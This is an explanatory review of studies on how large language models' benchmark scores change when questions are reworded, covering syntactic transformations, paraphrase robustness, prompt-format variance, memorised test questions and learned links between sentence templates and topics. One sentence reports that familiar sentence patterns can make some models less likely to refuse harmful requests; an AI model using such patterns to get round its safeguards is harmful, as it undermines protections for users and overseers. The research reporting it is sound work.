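Two tests of English grammar can rank the same models differently. The version that scored best on the SG suites gained 7.6 points over the ordinary model there but only 0.6 on BLiMP. Testing the ordinary model on a tenth of BLiMP shifted its score by about 0.2 points, so the BLiMP gain is barely detectable. The version with syntax trees did slightly better on BLiMP and gained almost nothing on the SG suites. When Huang and colleagues removed the graph feature that counts each word's links, the BLiMP score rose to 76.5% and the SG score fell to 75.3%.

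Huang and colleagues also added the graph layers to a pretrained GPT-2 and fine-tuned it on four language tasks, including a small inference dataset. On all four, it scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than a GPT-2 with the same extra training but no graphs. Before fine-tuning on these tasks, the two models had almost the same grammar scores, with 83.2% and 83.1% on BLiMP and 85.5% and 84.6% on the SG suites. The graphs may have helped with the tasks in some way other than improving grammar, or the gains may be partly chance. GiLT generated text more slowly than the ordinary model, at 43 tokens per second compared with 53, even when it considered only one graph at a time.

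## Rewording existing benchmarks by changing only the syntax

Researchers built the sentences in HANS and BLiMP to test one rule at a time. To find out whether scores on ordinary benchmarks also depend on sentence structure, researchers can rewrite the questions in a benchmark that developers already use, keeping the meaning but changing the syntax, and compare the scores. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues did this with 23 LLMs in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026). They also made a version of each benchmark with different words but the same structure, to compare the effects of syntax and word choice.

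Kostić and colleagues used three benchmarks. MMLU has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. SQuAD tests reading comprehension by having a model copy the answer to each question from a Wikipedia passage. They used 1,000 of its questions. AMEGA has 135 open questions about 20 medical cases. Another model marks the answers against clinical guidelines, with up to 50 points per case.

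### Two ways of rewording a question

Kostić and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to replace words with synonyms. They instructed it to preserve the meaning and keep technical terms. For SQuAD, they also instructed it to leave the answer in the passage unchanged.

To change the syntax, they ran a parser that labelled the subject, objects and clauses of each sentence. Fixed rules then determined which of eight transformations the sentence allowed. If it allowed several, the program picked one at random. For example, turning an active sentence into a passive one requires a direct object, a subject other than "it" and a main verb other than "have". Llama 3.3 70B then carried out the chosen transformation, changing only the main clause. The table shows three more transformations with invented sentences. The other four reverse these three and the active-to-passive change.

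| Transformation | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraposition (moving a clause from subject position to the end) | That the drug failed surprised the doctors. | It surprised the doctors that the drug failed. |
| Wh-movement (moving a question word to the front) | The treaty ended which war? | Which war did the treaty end? |
| Dative alternation | The nurse gave the patient a form. | The nurse gave a form to the patient. |

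The next table shows a real MMLU question in all three versions.

| Part of the question | Original | Synonyms | New syntax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | Abraham Maslow proposed the idea that … | Abraham Maslow proposed the concept that … | The idea that … was proposed by Abraham Maslow. |
| Maslow's idea | some motives are more imperative to survival than others | some motivations are more crucial to existence than others | (same as original) |
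| Question | Which of the following approaches expresses this? | Which of the following methods expresses this? | This is expressed by which of the following approaches? |
| Option A | Homeostatic regulation | Equilibrium regulation | (same as original) |
| Option B | Goal-setting | Objective-establishing | (same as original) |
| Option C | Expectancy-value | Anticipation-benefit | (same as original) |
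| Option D (correct) | Hierarchy of needs | Ladder of necessities | (same as original) |

### What the rewording cost

The table gives the average results and the results for two models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 1B. GPT-OSS-120B is an open model from OpenAI with the highest MMLU score of the 23 models, and Gemma 3 1B is a very small model from Google. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which here measure how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

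| Benchmark | Model | Original score | Loss from synonyms | Loss from new syntax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (%) | Average of 23 | 67.3 | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1 | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| | Gemma 3 1B | 38.8 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| SQuAD (F1, out of 100) | Average of 23 | 85.8 | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 87.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| | Gemma 3 1B | 77.6 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| AMEGA (out of 50) | Average of 23 | 33.3 | 1.25 | 0.54 |
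| | GPT-OSS-120B | 39.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| | Gemma 3 1B | 26.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

On average, changing the syntax lowered scores far less than BERT's failures on HANS would suggest. On AMEGA, five of the models scored slightly higher on the reworded version.

To check whether such small losses could be due to chance, Kostić and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions that a model got right in one version and wrong in the other. If *b* questions went from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, the statistic is

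(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

If changes in both directions were equally likely, the statistic would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time. GPT-5-mini, for example, lost 1.8 points on MMLU, or about 285 questions, when the syntax changed. If *b* were 800 and *c* were 515, the statistic would be 62, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The syntactic loss was significant for 19 of the 23 models on MMLU but only five on AMEGA.

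GPT-5-mini would also have had a net loss of 285 correct answers if 5,000 had gone from right to wrong and 4,715 from wrong to right. The statistic would then be 8.4, which is still significant, but well over half of the model's answers would have switched between right and wrong. Kostić and colleagues report only the net loss, so their results don't show how consistent the models were on individual questions.

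Larger models tended to lose more on MMLU but less on SQuAD. The correlation between a model's size (on a logarithmic scale) and its loss from new syntax was 0.72 on MMLU and −0.79 on SQuAD. For synonyms it was 0.84 on MMLU, −0.47 on SQuAD and −0.67 on AMEGA. Kostić and colleagues conclude that greater size can make a model more fragile, but the MMLU result is partly due to low starting scores. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and two of the smallest models scored only 13.3% and 25.7% before the rewording, so their scores had little room to fall. Llama 3.3 70B was more robust than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B when the loss is measured as a share of the points by which each model beat guessing. The 70B model lost 1.6 of 55.4 points, or 3%, while the 8B model lost 2.3 of 37.8, or 6%.

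### How many pairs of models change places

A loss that was the same for every model would not affect anyone who uses a benchmark only to choose between models. To see whether the order changed, Kostić and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. It takes every pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

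Twenty-three models form 253 pairs (23 × 22 / 2). A τ of 0.87 means about 16 of these pairs change order, because (237 − 16) / 253 ≈ 0.87. A τ of 0.99 means about one pair does.

| Benchmark | τ, synonyms | Pairs that change order | τ, new syntax | Pairs that change order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 0.98 | 2 or 3 | 0.99 | 1 |
| SQuAD | 0.93 | 9 | 0.87 | about 16 |
| AMEGA | 0.89 | 14 | 0.87 | about 16 |

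Changing the syntax of SQuAD altered the models' ranking more than substituting synonyms did, even though it lowered their scores less. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, rose from 14th to 9th place.

Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards for complex tasks are brittle. But the three benchmarks also differ in size and in how close together the models score. On SQuAD, eight of the 23 models had original F1 scores between 87 and 90, so a change of two points could move a model several places. MMLU has about 16 times as many questions, and its scores ranged from 13% to 86%. A fairer comparison would use the same number of questions from each benchmark and include a baseline, such as how often pairs of models change order between two random halves of the original test.

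### Faults in the reworded tests

Kostić and colleagues infer from the larger losses on synonyms that LLMs rely more on surface patterns of words than on grammatical structure. This assumes that the two kinds of rewording preserve meaning equally well, and the Maslow question is evidence that they do not. The synonym version replaces "hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, with "ladder of necessities", which is not an established term. It also changes "expectancy-value", the name of a rival theory that a student would need to recognise to reject, to "anticipation-benefit". Llama 3.3 70B made these substitutions despite instructions to keep technical terms, so a model that answers this version incorrectly may still know the psychology.

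The SQuAD results support the same conclusion. Synonyms could not alter the correct answer there, and they lowered scores by only about a quarter more than new syntax did, whereas on MMLU the drop from synonyms was nearly five times as large as the drop from new syntax. Kostić and colleagues also scored SQuAD by whether an answer was similar in meaning to the correct one. By that measure, the 23 models lost an average of 1.8 points to synonyms and almost as many, 1.7, to new syntax.

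The average losses from syntactic changes may understate the effect of new syntax, because they include questions that do not fit any of the eight transformations. For example, "Which of the following is true?" has no direct object, and its question word is already the subject, so the program would leave it unchanged. Kostić and colleagues do not report how many such questions there were. If half of the MMLU questions changed, the average loss of 1.64 points would mean a loss of about 3.3 points on those questions. If only about a fifth changed, the loss on those questions would be about as large as the average loss from synonyms.

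Changing a passage's syntax can also remove the exact wording of a SQuAD answer. Suppose a passage contains "The council closed the bridge in 1911" and the expected answer is "closed the bridge". The passive version, "The bridge was closed by the council in 1911", no longer contains those three words in that order. A model that copies its answer from the passage, as the task requires, would then lose marks. Kostić and colleagues describe a safeguard against this only for synonyms.

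They report no human check of either kind of rewording, so it is unclear how many items were broken. Broken items inflate the measured loss from new syntax, while items that kept their original structure reduce it. The 1.64-point figure is therefore good evidence that new syntax had little effect on overall MMLU scores, but weak evidence of how models handle sentences whose structure has really changed.

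The models are also fairly old, with none newer than August 2025, and they include neither a Claude model nor the full-size GPT-5. Under Bowman's rule for reporting failures, these results should be described as findings about models from 2024 and 2025.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier, larger study that did not separate syntax from vocabulary. It used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each question from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, left the answer options unchanged, and tested 34 models. The paper's text gives 53,966 questions, but the counts in its table add up to 52,966.

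Most models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 lost accuracy, five stayed about the same and one improved. The models' rankings were stable, with τ above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. Individual answers were much less stable. On average, a model did not choose the same option for all six versions of a question in 15% to 30% of cases.

The stable rankings partly reflect the choice of models, whose average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%. Models that far apart will keep their order under almost any rewording. Six of them had nearly identical scores on every benchmark, averaging 24%, as a program would if it always picked the same option number. Such a program would be perfectly consistent without knowing any of the answers. More consistent models tended to be less accurate among those with up to 15 billion parameters (a correlation of −0.51), but more accurate among larger ones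 (0.79).

Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked the paraphrases by hand. They cite as evidence of quality that models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases grew. But adding a paraphrase can never reduce the number of distinct answers, and one that changed the meaning would also increase it. They also instructed GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments. This could spoil questions in HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, which asks a model to choose the right continuation of a text that often breaks off mid-sentence.

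Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, filtered their paraphrases more carefully. They discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They kept a remaining paraphrase only if it passed an LLM judge's check and an NLI model classified each version as entailing the other. People who judged about 1,250 of the surviving pairs agreed that the two questions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

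Across 13 models and four benchmarks of factual questions and mathematics, rewording usually changed average scores by no more than five points. Yet in the worst case, 47% of questions produced conflicting results across their paraphrases. GPT-4.1's results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, show how both can be true. It scored 94.0% on the original wording and 89.7% on average across all wordings. It scored 93.6% when each question was marked by its most common result across wordings, so most of the lost points came from occasional failures on questions it usually got right. Some of those failures may be due to faulty paraphrases, since people rejected up to 8% of the paraphrase pairs.

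These paraphrases mix new words with new syntax. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of which changes cause errors, because it compares 32 separate transformations on eight open models. Splitting a problem into a series of small questions made 48.9% of previously correct answers wrong, while adding blank space did so for 11.7%. Changes of wording and style, including switches between active and passive, were mostly less damaging than changes of tone or organisation. This fits the small losses that Kostić and colleagues found from syntactic changes.

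Thakur and colleagues' worst-case figures show a larger drop. GPT-OSS-20B solved 94.8% of GSM8K problems as published, but only 38.0% in every version. This is a very strict standard, because each problem had about 20 rewordings on average. A model with an independent 5% chance of failing each rewording would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lose more correct answers than they gain from rewording, but a model that starts at 95% can gain at most five percentage points.

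Only LLMs checked that the meaning had not changed, and the paper's own example raises doubts about whether it was preserved. The original problem gives the thickness of several books and asks for the total. The most damaging kind of rewording turns it into a string of questions, and the part printed in the paper contains none of the measurements. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, answered that it had insufficient information, which is correct if the rest of the rewording also leaves out the measurements.

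### Separating wording from other causes

An answer that changes after a rewording might have changed anyway, because an LLM can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variance in correctness into three parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between versions of a question + variance between runs of the same version.

If researchers run each version only once, they cannot separate the last two terms, so the effect they attribute to wording is an upper bound on the real one.

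*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group as *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested four models on seven wordings of each question and collected five answers to each wording. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Changing the wording produced more disagreement than repeating it in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right. Wording therefore has an effect of its own, although more than a third of the disagreement in the Qwen3 example would have occurred without any rewording.

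The main experiment tested more than 20 models, and the typical model got 37% of MMLU questions right in some wordings and wrong in others. Human judges agreed with the equivalence checks on about 97% to 98% of the pairs they saw, though none of those pairs came from MMLU.

This instability can change which model looks better. Suppose one model always answers the same 60% of questions correctly and always fails the rest, while another answers each question correctly in 60% of its wordings. Both average 60%. If a user tries five wordings and needs at least one right answer, the first model succeeds on 60% of questions and the second on 99%. If the user needs all five answers to be right, the first still succeeds on 60% but the second on only 8%.

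Real models also differ, though less sharply. GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B had nearly equal averages on a test of using software tools, but GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead when all five answers had to be right and 6.8 points behind when only one did. In about half of the 118 pairs of models with averages within two points of each other, which model scored higher depended on which standard Faghih and colleagues applied.

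Leaderboard scores also depend on the rest of the prompt. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) kept the questions the same and varied the instructions (four wordings), the order of the answer options (four orders) and the number of solved examples (none or two). This produced 32 scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, for each of 15 open models with at most 7 billion parameters. Li and Ni then calculated how much of the variance among each model's scores came from each factor.

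| Model | Gap between lowest and highest score | Instruction wording | Option order | Number of examples | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 8 points | 71% | 1% | 4% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 26 points | 19% | 0% | 73% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52 points | 29% | 0% | 41% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.1 points | 9% | 46% | 26% | 19% |

The first two models have the same developer and size, yet wording explains most of the variation in one and the number of examples explains most of it in the other. Option order explains 46% of the variance for Qwen2.5 7B, but that model's scores barely varied, so the effect of option order was small.

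Changing the number of examples in the prompt sometimes reversed the ranking of two models. Llama 3.2 3B beat Qwen2 1.5B by 3.8 points with no examples but lost to it by 16.6 points with two. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals among 270 comparisons on four benchmarks, and 15 of them involved Llama 3.2 3B. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy recovered from 67% to 89% when they presented the two examples as earlier turns in a chat instead of pasting them in before the question. Most of the reversals therefore seem to come from Llama 3.2 3B's poor performance with pasted examples.

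The scoring method can matter even more. Some test programs score the answer a model writes, while others check which option the model assigns the highest probability. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) combined this choice with different prompt formats and option orders to make 26 test set-ups, and ran 12 open models on the same 3,679 questions in each. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored from 31% to 89%, depending on the set-up. On average, models answered 60% of the questions correctly under every option order, 40% under every prompt format, and only 31% under every scoring method.

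The top of the table was fairly stable. Two of the 12 models won 24 of the 26 set-ups between them, usually by around 100 questions or more, and two others won one each, by one question and by three. But one model's scores varied by 58 points across set-ups, far more than the 1.64-point drop that new syntax caused on MMLU. Someone comparing scores from two leaderboards has more reason to worry about how each one collected its answers than about whether the questions were active or passive.

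Unstable answers can also mean that a question is hard. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, gave models seven versions of problems from mathematics competitions, including a rephrased one, one in Chinese and one written as a dialogue. Qwen3 8B solved one problem in its original form, then chose the right option in two of the seven versions, chose a wrong one in three, and gave no usable answer in the other two. Models were generally less consistent on problems that other models tended to get wrong, with average correlations of 0.53 and 0.56 on two benchmarks. A model that is only partly able to solve a problem may change its answer after any change to the wording, even if it has no difficulty with the new sentence structure.

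### Memorised test questions

SQuAD has been public since 2016 and MMLU since 2020, so models may have been trained on the published questions. If so, reworded questions would be harder because they are less familiar, and lower scores would not show that the models handle syntax badly. Kostić and colleagues suggest that the top model on a leaderboard may just be the one that has best adapted to the benchmark's language.

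Some evidence supports this explanation. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports signs of leaked text for 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions. When the researchers rewrote 100 questions to refer to things indirectly, six models lost 7.0 points on average. They lost 19.8 points in both law and ethics, where leaked text was common. But 100 questions across six subjects is a small sample, and an indirect reference can make a question harder even for someone who never saw the original.

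*None of the Others* (2025) replaced the correct option with a statement that none of the other options was right, so that models could not just recognise the answer. Scores fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and by 50% on a private exam that models were unlikely to have seen. If memorisation explains the difference between the two, it accounts for only a small part of the fall.

New questions offer a cleaner test because a model cannot have memorised their wording. *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of altered olympiad problems, used GPT-4o to rephrase its problems and found that models scored about the same on both versions. Only one of the 12 models compared did noticeably worse on the rephrased problems, and that difference was small enough to be chance. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, all 13 models lost between three and seven points on average on paraphrased questions from GSM8K,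 which dates from 2021. Memorised wording could explain the contrast between the two results, but the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in how their questions were paraphrased.

Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. A model that relied on familiar wording should do best on the original questions, but Faghih and colleagues found many questions that models got wrong as published and right when paraphrased. Lunardi and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by comparing older and newer benchmarks. Paraphrasing hurt slightly more models on the older ones, but with only six benchmarks the correlation (−0.33) was not significant.

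The eight transformations that Kostić and colleagues used could provide a better test because they come in opposite pairs. If models find passives harder, turning a passive question into an active one should raise their scores. If models have memorised the published wording, changes in either direction should lower their scores. The same might happen if models have learned to link sentence patterns to topics. Kostić and colleagues do not report results for each transformation, but they have released the reworded benchmarks, so other researchers could make the comparison.

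## Sentence patterns that models tie to a subject area

A model that has learned to link a sentence pattern with a topic can score well while the questions keep the usual pattern, but may fail when the pattern changes. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that LLMs can learn such links and sometimes answer from the pattern even when the words no longer make sense. This shortcut resembles those that HANS exposed, but it depends on the order of parts of speech rather than on words that two sentences share.

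A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that occurs often in a body of text. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If a model sees this sequence mostly in questions about countries, the sequence itself becomes evidence that the answer is a country.

### Five versions of one question

To find out what a model's answer depends on, Shaib and colleagues write each prompt in five versions.

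| Version | Example | Parts of speech | Meaning | What the answer "France" would show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Kept | Kept | The model is right, but it could be using the meaning, the wording or the pattern. |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Kept | Kept | The model is right and does not need the exact words. |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Kept | Broken | The model ignored a word that leaves the question without an answer. |
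| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Kept | Broken | The pattern, or just the name "Paris", was enough. |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Changed | Kept | The model is right without the familiar pattern. |

"France" is the correct answer to the exact, synonym and paraphrase versions. The other two versions have no correct answer, so a model that answers "France" to them is making a mistake.

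The name "Paris" alone could prompt the answer "France". To separate the effect of the name from that of the pattern, the researchers also put the name into a template from another subject area. They call a prompt "in-domain" if it uses the template that goes with the fact in the training data, and "cross-domain" if it uses another one. The expected answer is the same in both cases.

### One template for each relation

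Shaib and colleagues first built a training set in which they controlled which templates appeared with which topics. They used facts from Wikipedia, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as Paris, "country" and France. The set has 21,606 examples, with 10,225 subjects and 17 relations. In this experiment a "domain" is one relation, such as country or occupation, which is much narrower than a subject area like geography.

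Each relation had a single template. For "country", the prompt was "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", and the model had to complete it with "France". The researchers kept the wording neutral because a phrase like "is located in" would have revealed the relation.

They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open family of models. The table gives the percentage of expected answers from the versions that had already learned to follow instructions. Each cell shows the in-domain result, then the cross-domain one.

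| Version | 1B parameters | 7B | 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 |
| Synonym | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 |
| Antonym | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 |
| Disfluent | 24 → 25 | 22 → 27 | 13 → 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 |

With a template from another relation, the largest model's accuracy on exact prompts fell from 94% to 40%. The average drop across these three models and three others without instruction training was 51 points, and it was no smaller for larger models. Larger models did handle paraphrases better, as replacing the exact prompt with a paraphrase in-domain lowered accuracy by 40 points for the 1B model but only 10 for the 13B model.

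Given "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", a model wrongly answered "province" instead of "Spain". That template belonged to the relation "instance of", which concerns what kind of thing the subject is. The model had learned to associate the template with that relation, so it answered with a kind of place.

This is clear evidence that a model can learn the link, but following it may not have been a mistake. The sentence about Catalonia leaves the relation unspecified, and "province" completes it about as well as "Spain" does. The template was the only clue to the relation, and training had taught the model to use it. The 54-point fall therefore measures how strongly the model learned the link, but it is a poor guide to how often such a link would cause errors on questions that specify the relation.

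The antonym results also need care, because not every antonym prompt reverses the meaning. The 13B model scored 93% on both synonyms and antonyms in-domain, which Shaib and colleagues take as a sign that syntax can override meaning. Some antonym prompts do reverse the meaning, such as "Common ignorance suggests that Paris rarely connects to". But the prompt for "country" is "Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with". To lack a detachment is to be attached, so "France" is still a sensible answer.

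The results on disfluent prompts are the hardest to explain if models rely on parts of speech. These prompts keep the part-of-speech sequence, yet in-domain accuracy on them was between 7% and 28% across all six models. The models usually answered them incorrectly, whereas Zewe writes in an article for MIT News that the models often gave the correct answer "even when the question was complete nonsense".

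### Two conditions for a diagnosis

Shaib and colleagues set two conditions that must hold before anyone concludes that a model relies on a link between syntax and domain. The model must do well on prompts that preserve the meaning, and there must be a large gap between its in-domain and cross-domain results. They measure the gap with a quantity defined for each domain:

R = average probability of the expected answer on meaning-breaking prompts + average probability on meaning-preserving prompts.

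They call R a "risk", although a higher value means the model gives the expected answer more often. To illustrate, we can use the 13B model's accuracies in place of the probabilities. In-domain, R is (0.93 + 0.13) / 2 + (0.94 + 0.93) / 2, or about 1.47. Cross-domain, it is (0.56 + 0.24) / 2 + (0.40 + 0.42) / 2 = 0.81.

About four fifths of that gap comes from the exact and synonym prompts. A model that had linked particular words to a domain, and knew nothing of the syntax, could produce a similar gap. To tell such cases apart, the researchers also compare a model's results with a set of profiles:

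| Explanation | In-domain | Cross-domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned the task | High on exact, synonym and paraphrase; low on antonym and disfluent | Same |
| Memorised the pair of names | High on everything | High on everything |
| Linked words to the domain | High on exact and synonym; low on antonym and disfluent | Low |
| Linked syntax to the domain | High on exact, synonym, antonym and disfluent | Low |

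OLMo-2 13B falls between the last two rows, because it did well on antonyms and badly on disfluent prompts.

### Weaker results on existing models

Shaib and colleagues then tested models that they had not fine-tuned. They used FlanV2, a collection of older datasets turned into instructions by inserting each item into fixed templates. OLMo-2-7B had trained on these datasets. The researchers could not confirm that GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick had also trained on them, and they call their conclusions about those two models speculative.

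They did not know which templates a model had seen with which items, so they tried every item with every template. They counted a combination as in-domain if the model answered correctly and as cross-domain if it didn't. They dropped items that the model got right with every template. The table covers three tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140), natural language inference (E-SNLI) and summarising news articles (Newsroom).

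| Task | Model | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment140 | OLMo-2-7B | 85 → 48 | 46 → 33 | 15 → 14 | 59 → 24 |
| | Llama-4-Maverick | 33 → 33 | 67 → 22 | 83 → 56 | 50 → 67 |
| | GPT-4o | 69 → 36 | 50 → 14 | 50 → 50 | 75 → 57 |
| E-SNLI | OLMo-2-7B | 61 → 46 | 35 → 29 | 33 → 31 | 48 → 43 |
| | Llama-4-Maverick | 84 → 81 | 53 → 53 | 60 → 56 | 72 → 73 |
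| | GPT-4o | 44 → 21 | 89 → 72 | 89 → 74 | 33 → 21 |
| Newsroom | OLMo-2-7B | 53 → 36 | 22 → 18 | 22 → 25 | 66 → 39 |
| | GPT-4o | 81 → 38 | 63 → 25 | 52 → 25 | 70 → 62 |

GPT-4o's summaries fit the syntax profile best. Its in-domain scores were above 50% on all four versions, and three of them fell by 27 points or more. OLMo-2-7B, the only model known to have been trained on the data, lost 37 points on synonym prompts in Sentiment140. But it did poorly on antonym and disfluent prompts even in-domain, so it seems to link the domain more to words than to syntax.

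Other results show little or no effect. Llama-4-Maverick's scores on E-SNLI barely changed, and Shaib and colleagues infer that it had memorised the items. A simpler explanation is that it had more or less learned the task, because in both domains it did better on the versions that kept the meaning. GPT-4o's scores on E-SNLI match none of the profiles, since it scored 89% on nonsense but only 44% on synonyms.

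The way the researchers sorted the prompts also creates a gap by itself. Suppose a model gets half the items right 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, whatever the template. The combinations of item and template it answers correctly will mostly involve easy items, and those it gets wrong will mostly involve hard ones. On synonyms, it would score 75% "in-domain" and 37.5% "cross-domain", a gap as large as OLMo-2-7B's, without having linked any template to a subject area. Dropping the items it got right every time would narrow this gap but not close it. Since OLMo-2-7B's training data is public, a better test would be to sort its prompts by the templates that actually accompanied each item in that data.

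Some of the samples also look tiny. Llama-4-Maverick's Sentiment140 scores are all multiples of 1/6 in-domain and 1/9 cross-domain, as they would be with six and nine prompts respectively.

Shaib and colleagues' paper also reports that familiar sentence patterns can make some models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Three objections and the replies

In real training data, a topic rarely has just one sentence pattern, so the fine-tuning experiment is an extreme case. Shaib and colleagues say they kept the templates distinct for simplicity and that their results hold without this assumption. Their evidence that the results hold comes from the tests on existing models, which are less convincing for the reasons above.

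*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides better support with a study of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released the data that turned it into an assistant. About 250 of the roughly 940,000 examples pair a question about when someone invented something they did not invent, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with a response that rejects the premise. Tülu 3 learned to reject true premises in the same format and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, though nobody designed the data to teach this. The format includes the word "invent" as well as a sentence pattern, so the example does not isolate the effect of syntax, but it shows that ordinary training data can tie a form of question to the wrong response.

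Newer models make similar mistakes. When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The cause is harder to establish for this model because its training data is not public.

Memorised pairs, such as Paris and France, cannot fully explain the models' correct answers. Shaib and colleagues argue that a model relying on such pairs would give the same answer under any template, whereas OLMo-2's accuracy fell by more than half in several cases. Memorisation could still account for many of the expected answers that models gave after the template changed, and for some of the in-domain successes on antonyms.

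The last objection is that a sequence of parts of speech represents syntax only crudely. For example, two of Shaib and colleagues' prompts, "Common knowledge suggests that Nintendo typically pairs with" and "Luminous staplers hover beneath Nintendo violently evaporates inside", have the same sequence under the paper's coarse labels, which count "that" as a preposition. But "that" introduces a clause in the first prompt, and the second has no coherent structure. The disfluent prompts may therefore break the syntax as well as the meaning, which would help explain the low scores on them. They also replace most of the small grammatical words, such as "is" and "with", that the antonym prompts often keep.

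Shaib and colleagues concede that syntax and meaning are hard to separate completely, and say they chose part-of-speech sequences because one sequence can carry many meanings. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) also treats sentences as having the same syntax if their part-of-speech sequences match, and uses 2,098 sentences built on 96 sequences. This method is convenient because a program can check for matches, but it supports conclusions about word-class patterns more than about syntax as linguists define it.

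### Failed maths problems in simpler sentences

If models depend on familiar sentence patterns, rewording a question they got wrong to fit a familiar pattern should sometimes lead them to the right answer. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested this on school maths problems in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, using four benchmarks and five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They suspected that models treat problems with similar syntax as similar problems, and so apply the wrong method when a problem has an unusual structure.

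To measure how complex a problem's syntax is, they adapted Dependency Locality Theory, which concerns how hard sentences are for people to process. A parser links each word to the word it depends on, called its head. Every word then gets three costs:

- **Discourse:** 1 if the word is a noun, name, number or verb, and otherwise 0.
- **Integration:** the number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs between the word and its head.
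- **Storage:** the number of grammatical elements that the sentence still needs at that point.

In "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday", five words have a discourse cost. "Horses" depends on "brushes", and "12" stands between them, so "horses" has an integration cost of 1. "Melissa" adds to the storage cost because a subject needs a verb. The score for a whole problem is

total integration / total discourse + highest storage / number of words + total discourse.

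This score rises with length because its last term counts nouns, names, numbers and verbs, although Williamson and colleagues describe it as independent of length. For the sentence about Melissa, that term contributes 5 and the other two add about 1 at most. A long problem in short, simple sentences will therefore score higher than a short problem with a complicated structure.

On GSM8K, the problems each model failed had higher average scores than those it solved, a significant difference for all five models. That may only mean that longer problems are harder, perhaps because they take more steps. The difference was significant for four models on SVAMP, three on ASDiv and one on MultiArith.

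For each failed problem, the researchers found the solved problem with the most similar sentence structure. They had Llama 3 8B rewrite the failed problem to match that structure, then gave the rewritten version to the original model. The table compares accuracy before and after rewriting for two of the benchmarks. The complexity gap is the average complexity score of the failed problems minus that of the solved ones.

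| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Complexity gap | MultiArith accuracy | Complexity gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | 37.8% → 46.0% | 2.81 | 77.6% → 82.4% | 0.05 |
| Granite 7B | 24.0% → 35.7% | 3.27 | 50.0% → 65.5% | −0.28 |
| Llama 8B | 75.4% → 83.3% | 4.57 | 94.8% → 98.3% | −0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.3% → 59.7% | 3.23 | 70.7% → 85.2% | −0.38 |
| Qwen 7B | 84.5% → 88.9% | 5.15 | 97.1% → 97.6% | 2.07 |

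Accuracy could not have fallen, because the researchers rewrote only the problems that a model had failed. They did not check how many solved problems the model would get wrong after the same rewriting, or compare the results with those from rewording that left the structure equally complex. Faghih and colleagues had found that ordinary paraphrases also turn some wrong answers into right ones, so part of the gain would probably have occurred anyway.

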